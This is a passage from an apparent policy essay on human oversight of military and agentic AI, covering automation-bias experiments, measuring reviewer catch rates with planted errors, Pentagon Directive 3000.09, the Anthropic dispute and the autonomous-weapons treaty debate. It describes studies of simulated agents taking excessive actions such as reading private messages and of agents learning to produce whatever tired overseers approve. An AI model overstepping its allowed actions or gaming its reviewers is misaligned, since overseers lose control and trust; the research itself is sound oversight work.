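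The legal scholar Rosa Villar goes further in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, arguing that a person in the loop can make a weapon seem legitimate without making it any safer. The laws of war require a judgement about the particular circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while doing so. Villar argues that software that turns phone records and images into a finished target profile has already selected which facts matter, so the operator who authorises a strike lacks the context to judge whether it is lawful. Villar accepts programs that only present information and leave people to identify targets.

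Villar is right that a finished profile hides the reasoning behind it, but an operator with access to the underlying evidence and time to read it may still reach an independent judgement. The problem also extends beyond machine-made profiles. The entry for the school in Minab came from a conventional database, and its reviewers approved it anyway.

AI-written intelligence can also introduce errors. During the war, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began making plans in response. The report was false and staff had used AI to produce it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An officer asked to approve an operation against the ship would have needed to question the report itself, since everything based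 on it might have looked correct.

Answering such questions takes trained people, and the Pentagon has been short of them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing a congressional audit, that the office that oversees the Pentagon's use of AI had filled only three of ten posts in February 2026, the month the war began. Hegseth had also drastically cut a separate office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026).

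A commander could instead limit the pace of strikes on fixed targets to what analysts can review. If two analysts each spent an hour on every target, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 200 analysts working ten-hour shifts. That is a small number for the American military, but Shanahan described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

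## Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

The value of a checkpoint depends heavily on the catch rate, *h* in the checkpoint inequality. Accidents like the Tornado shootdown show that reviewers miss some errors, but they don't show what proportion reviewers miss, because nobody counts the wrong recommendations that reviewers stop. Experiments can measure this proportion because the experimenters know which recommendations are wrong.

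### Students and pilots with an automated aid

In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to operate a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted.

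According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students using a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen.

Skitka adds in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, that the aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. An imperfect aid can reduce total errors while causing some that people would not have made alone. This is worthwhile if all errors do similar harm, but not if one of the aid's wrong instructions is to fire a missile.

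Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence to do so.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

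*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to military targeting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

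Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

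A reviewer with a little experience of AI may rely on it more than a beginner would. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since about half of the AI's advice was right. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken it earlier. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the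 civilians, when AI was more familiar.

These results are less useful for estimating a catch rate than they seem. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a dangerously high rate of wrongful vetoes. But the count appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials nearly equals the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, whether or not they disagreed with it. The same method would make the error rates of 8.3% and 18.2% too low, because someone who was already wrong and received the same wrong advice would count as having resisted it.

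### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments require people to review automated decisions without evidence that such review works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise that a person has discretion to override the machine, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

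His evidence comes from laboratories and public services. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and these overrides have increased detention and, in several studies, widened racial disparities. Reviewers can therefore do harm by overriding a machine as well as by deferring to it.

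Green's second argument is that the promise of human review legitimises flawed systems. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the scores are pointless if they cannot change any sentence. If they can, they need to be reliable, and a judge's discretion does not make them reliable.

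Green acknowledges some evidence that reviewers do catch errors. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a program that scores families for risk. He argues, however, that checking a prediction is harder than making one, especially when the machine predicts better than the reviewer. A reviewer may still have evidence that the machine lacks, like the sensor data that exposed NORAD's false alarm in June 1980.

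A low catch rate can also be good enough. In the earlier example of a wholly irreversible action, the reviewer needed to catch only about 14% of the errors, and even the students in the flight simulator caught more than that. But a low catch rate is enough only if wrongful vetoes are rare or do little harm, and that condition fails when judges wrongly detain people.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. He does not want governments simply to remove the reviewers, and an agency could still use a checkpoint that performs well in tests. But it could not use an untested checkpoint to justify adopting a system that it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

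### Blame without control

A weak checkpoint can still be useful to an organisation because it provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

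Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated further and deserves some of the blame, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such an unreliable system.

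Blaming the operator also makes people less likely to fix the cause. If the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had examined only the crew's decision to fire, the next crew would have faced the same misleading display.

Holding people accountable does not necessarily make them more careful either. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The result therefore does not show that an organisation can produce the same effect by threatening punishment.

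### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, can ask a person to approve each important step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that here "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent produces more plans and explanations than a person can follow, and constant requests for approval wear down the person's attention. People also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce whatever tired people accept.

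One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Their argument is stronger on short-term attention than on lasting loss of skill, where some of the evidence comes from users' own reports and early research on other tasks, such as writing essays.

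*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well people control an agent over a short session. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages. One group, which had to approve every action, blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so it blocked excessive actions at about ten times the rate of necessary ones.

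A second group had to decide only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask them each time, and when it asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times out of three. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

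Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is a better test of an irreversible action, and the group that reviewed every action blocked it about 65% of the time. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, which makes that group's result less certain.

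Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who check an agent's work after it has finished. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web themselves. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual record of the agent's steps, and 77% with a new interface that highlighted the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

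The published averages imply that this small improvement came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers, since they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. When they missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that users' confidence is a poor way to judge an interface.

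### What has helped and what has failed

The clearest improvement came from teaching people about automation bias. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the flight simulator, either alone or in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, a catch rate of 36%. Those who had learned how people over-rely on automation followed 2.59, a catch rate of 57%. The training did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

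In the same experiment, adding a second person made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors either. These results are a reason to doubt that a second signature or an on-screen warning will make a checkpoint much safer.

Explaining the machine's recommendations to reviewers has not reliably helped either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

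Recording their own judgement of the evidence before seeing the machine's can help reviewers avoid anchoring on its answer. Green calls this promising, but it is not a complete solution. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, and some still switched to the wrong answer. Pathologists did the same when estimating the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments.

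More time helps if the reviewer has something to check. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger when they gave in to wrong advice, but it did not make them give in more often. The participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each, long enough to read a short description but not to investigate it. Even the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues think journalists probably misreported, would leave little time to consult another source.

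Correcting the machine should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who can approve an action with one click but must write a report to refuse it has a similar incentive to approve.

The effect of giving reviewers fewer cases is harder to evaluate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what people want. But in Yan's experiment, cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not raise the catch rate. Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, so the experiment could not show whether fewer requests would help someone at the end of an eight-hour shift.

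Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, or they can't stop anything. But authority isn't enough, since the American judges had full authority and often used it badly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval and removing targets that reward them for approving more cases. These precautions are sensible, but they need testing like any other part of the checkpoint.

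Planting errors among the real cases measures reviewers' performance and may also keep them alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. In the first flight-simulator experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Occasional planted errors could preserve some of that suspicion when the machine is usually right.

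### Testing a review step

An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting known errors and recording what reviewers do with them. It should count their final decisions, not how often they change their minds, to avoid the problem in the aircraft experiments. It also needs to count wrongful vetoes, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error.

Suppose a team plants 100 wrong actions among 10,000 proposals and gets these results:

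| | Reviewer vetoes | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted wrong actions | 50 | 50 |
| 9,900 right actions | 198 | 9,702 |

The reviewers catch 50% of wrong actions and veto 2% of right ones. Because right actions are far more common, the reviewers have still stopped almost four of them for every wrong one. That may be acceptable if a wrongful veto delays an account freeze by an hour, but not if it lets a missile through. Someone also has to investigate vetoes of actions that the team did not plant, since some of those actions will be real machine errors.

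The test needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

The errors also need to be about as rare as they are in real use. Half of the answers in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were wrong, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Reviewers who expect errors that often will probably be more suspicious than those who see one error in a hundred cases. At that rate, a test with 100 planted errors requires 10,000 cases. If each reviewer normally handles 200 cases a day, ten reviewers would need five days.

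The team should run the test at the normal pace and throughout normal shifts, then repeat it when the workload rises or a software update changes the kinds of errors the machine makes. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the measured rate may not last unless the team keeps planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the test is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees. A team that uses the results to decide when reviewers need a break or more training has less reason to single out individuals.

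Planted actions must never take effect, even if a reviewer approves them. For weapons, this means using a simulator or disconnecting the launcher.

Finally, the planted errors should resemble those that the machine and its data are likely to contain. A test for a targeting system should include obvious mistakes, such as coordinates in the sea, and also a school that the database lists as a military building, as in Minab.

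## The dispute over autonomous weapons

American policy has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. The main policy document, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. In 2026 the Pentagon fought one of its AI suppliers in court after a disagreement over such weapons, President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, and governments at a United Nations conference argued over whether to negotiate a treaty.

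### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who later co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, presented the revision to reporters. He called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

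The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that a weapon's design let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can exercise this judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then operates by itself. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. That flexibility also makes a breach of the rule hard to prove.

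Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Its developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and test it again after significant changes. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

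The directive also accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, but gives no figure for those levels. The definition excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets. An operator who picks out a particular column of enemy tanks and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the missile steers itself. If the operator instead sends the missile to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

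| Weapon | Who selects the target | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile | The operator | None |
| Supervised defence of a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | The machine, while an operator can intervene | None |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The machine | Before development and again before fielding |

The exemption for supervised defence covers missile defences such as Patriot. It applies only to weapons that fire at equipment, so a supervised gun that fired at people approaching a base would still need senior review.

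In that review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. This human checkpoint applies to the weapon as a whole, so a single approval may cover thousands of later attacks.

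The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds and ranks the targets, as long as an operator keeps control of the selection. The definition sets no minimum review time and does not require the operator to see any particular evidence. An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each name on a machine-made list, as +972 Magazine's sources described in Gaza, could therefore satisfy the definition.

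### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In an AI strategy memo from the same day, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

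Since American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" of its model also agrees to its use in such weapons. The remaining limits are the law, including the laws of war, and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

In February and March, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. Trump also ordered all federal agencies on social media to stop using its products. Within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, its main rival, OpenAI, had made its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*.

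Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation unlawful retaliation. Federal district judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order to the agencies. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising official policy, and could not articulate a reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

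Huamani reported the next day that the government was expected to fight the ruling. A narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned a different rule that the Pentagon was trying to use to apply the same label.

Lin's ruling concerns punishment for criticism. It doesn't settle how much human control a weapon needs, or whether a supplier or the government should decide. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government should decide. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army that depends on a supplier's consent may lose a capability during a war.

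The government's lawyers weakened that argument when they told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical equipment. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but a buyer who cannot evaluate a product has more reason to take its maker's warnings seriously. The directive also requires weapons to use technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and a model as opaque as the lawyers described would be hard to audit or explain.

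### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The update has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not specify how much human judgement the updated directive should require.

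It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition even if no one approved its attacks in advance. If an attack kills the wrong people, corrective action afterwards can only protect others.

The memorandum also addresses the dispute with Anthropic, although it does not name the company. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The firm also warns that the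 new directive could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI.

In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed only an update.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest known text. The Pentagon may have completed a revision internally. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but does not require it to tell the public.

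Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners aim for an initial capability by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers instead.

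In a separate memo of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Such records could be valuable, because commanders usually have to guess how much harm a delay does. But the records show only the harm from waiting, and a fair assessment would also need to count shots at the wrong aircraft and the refusals that prevented one. Having to report every refusal but not every approval also gives officials a reason to approve requests.

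### The 2027 defence bill

Congress sets much of its military policy through an annual defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to Liang, the draft largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also added rules to control it. The rules came mostly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

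The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what a system must have:

- human supervision, with a means to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The draft would also have written the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting its own policy. It would have created a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

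A power to intervene does little if the order cannot reach the weapon. When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone has to carry out its fail-safe by itself, such as returning to base or disarming. Even then, the records and the repository would help investigators learn how often these weapons choose the wrong target. But the committee gave an important role in that work to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

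The nuclear clause would have prohibited using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the policy Congress set in the 2025 act, this was a categorical ban. It did not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to address in a separate bill. Like the Lima statement, it also did not cover the warnings on which a president would act.

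The House version directed the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. A House Armed Services Committee draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so collecting such data had some support in both chambers.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on to reconcile the two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The committee's June rules will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the negotiated text and it becomes law. Negotiators can weaken or drop a committee's provisions, so the June draft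 indicates what senators wanted but may differ from the final bill.

### The UN review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objections can stop a proposal.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia objected to the procedure and argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons.

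The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The member states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but the states that blocked a mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

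Many states support some kind of treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for a preemptive ban. The two counts measure different things, since a treaty could regulate autonomous weapons without banning them.

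Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from using them, but it would not bind some of the countries most likely to build them.

### Jammed links and the pace of battle

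The practical case for weapons that need no person at the moment of attack comes largely from the war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the radio link as the main weakness of today's drones. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course, but a drone that could find and choose its own target would carry on.

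People are also a bottleneck. Bondar and Mande report that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and that one small attack drone typically requires three to six people. They argue that operators cannot process enough data or make decisions fast enough to run a larger uncrewed force.

These are empirical claims, and they support some kinds of autonomy better than others. Software that flies the drone and navigates without satellites would save most of the labour and still let a person choose the target. If jamming is worst close to the target, an operator can select a vehicle from a distance and let the drone home in on it after the link fails, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous. That leaves cases in which nobody can see the target until the drone is out of contact.

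The checkpoint model gives a rough estimate of how often links must fail before a rule requiring approval does more harm than good. With the figures from the earlier irreversible case, in which one action in ten is wrong, the rule reduces the expected loss by 3.64 when the link works and increases it by 9 when the link fails, because no attack can then go ahead. The table compares this case with two others.

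| Loss from a wrong attack | Loss from holding back a right one | Approval is the better rule if links fail in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | fewer than about 29% of attacks |
| 100 | 40 | fewer than about 11% of attacks |
| 200 | 20 | any share of attacks |

Jamming therefore justifies dropping human approval only if wrong attacks do limited harm or missed attacks are very damaging. A country that is losing a war may consider each missed attack very damaging. But in a town full of civilians, its drones may do so much harm by mistake that they should not attack at all without a link to an operator. Engineers can estimate how often links fail and how often software is wrong, but weighing civilian lives against military advantage is partly a moral judgement.

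Competition with Russia adds pressure to act. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement. The size of Russia's lead is unclear, because they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but also write that no one has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. They recommend that the United States begin by experimenting in its own training exercises, where it could learn some of the same things without endangering civilians.

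Their main proposal would extend oversight by widening the directive's definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. Such software would then need testing and senior review if it acted without an operator. The definition would still exclude a system in which a person formally approves each target, even if that person never rejected one.

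### Limits set before the attack

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people do not have to exercise control at the moment of attack. In their view, a commander who decides where a weapon may search, for how long and for what kind of target has already exercised judgement, and the machine only carries out that decision.

Limits set before a mission can prevent more errors than a last-minute veto. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack tanks in a valley where five harmless vehicles pass each hour, and the software mistakes one in 200 of them for a tank. A ten-hour mission would result in an average of 0.25 wrong attacks. Cutting the mission to one hour would reduce the average to 0.025. That would prevent 90% of the errors, compared with 50% for a reviewer who watched all ten hours and caught half of the mistakes.

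A shorter mission also finds fewer tanks, so the limit may reduce the military benefit just as sharply. The calculation also holds only while conditions in the valley stay as the commander expected. If families flee through it and traffic rises to 100 vehicles an hour, even the one-hour mission produces an average of 0.5 wrong attacks, twenty times as many as planned. A person watching at that moment would notice the increase, which had not yet happened when the commander set the limits that morning.

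Advance control therefore works better in more predictable places. It works well on the open sea or in a minefield that civilians cannot enter, and poorly in a city. The directive's rule that a weapon must break off or request further input when it cannot stay within its commander's intentions could help, if engineers translate it into conditions the machine can detect. For example, the drones could stop attacking once they count more than ten vehicles an hour, but this kind of safeguard protects people only against changes that somebody anticipated.

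The Tornado shootdown and the flight-simulator experiments suggest that an override in the last seconds is among the weakest safeguards. An operator watching twenty drones through a poor video link would probably do no better than the Patriot crew or the students.

That is a reason to work on testing, target criteria and mission limits before relying on an override, but a weaker reason to remove the override. An override that catches even one error in ten is worthwhile if it causes no delay and operators rarely stop a correct attack. The danger is that it helps to justify a system that officials would otherwise reject, as Green warned of human oversight in general.

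A late check can also miss an error that arose much earlier, as with the outdated database entry for the school in Minab. But control set beforehand also depends on the accuracy of the information that people use to set it.

### Law, responsibility and the moral objection

The Congressional Research Service lists three objections to autonomous weapons: operational risk, accountability, and compliance with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attacking only military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

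The objection about risk is empirical, and better machines could overcome it. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less dangerous to civilians. That may be true of some weapons in some places, but showing it requires realistic tests that include enough harmless objects to reveal errors like those behind the Patriot shootdowns.

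Most governments at the Geneva conference held that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Even if software can learn to recognise a tank, proportionality requires someone to judge whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths of people nearby. A commander can make that judgement beforehand if circumstances will stay the same throughout the mission. If they are likely to change, the commander has approved an attack whose real consequences nobody has weighed. The legal objection therefore depends partly on how fast circumstances change, which is an empirical question. It also depends on whether a machine's estimate could ever count as the judgement the law requires, which is a question of interpretation on which states disagree.

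Accountability also depends on what people could know and control. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander who sends drones into a crowded market is clearly to blame, but responsibility is much less clear if the commander set sensible limits and the software then made an error that no test had revealed. Blaming the commander for that error would create what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Blaming nobody, however, would leave the victims' families with no one held responsible. The records described in the Senate draft would help investigators find out whether the fault lay with the commander, the developers or the officials who approved the weapon.

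Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if tests showed that they made fewer errors than soldiers. They believe killing a person is so serious that another person must decide to do it, and that when an algorithm selects the target, no one has considered whether that individual should die.

Defenders reply that war has long included killing people without considering them individually. An artillery crew, for example, fires at coordinates and may never learn who was there. Defenders can also argue that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle. Opponents can respond that the artillery crew's commander at least chose where and when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose both the place and the time.

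Bondar and Mande also make the moral argument that armies should keep their own people out of danger. They cite the rescue of two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Protecting personnel is a strong reason to use uncrewed vehicles, but it supports removing the human decision only where remote control fails, because an operator at a distant base is already out of danger.

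The moral objection is strongest for weapons that target people and much weaker for those that intercept a missile or an uncrewed boat. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous anti-personnel weapons in particular. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction for a different purpose, exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they target equipment but not if they target people. The experts who meet in 2027 could start from that distinction, although a rule about equipment would still have to address equipment with people inside, such as a tank and its crew.

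## Automated cyber defence

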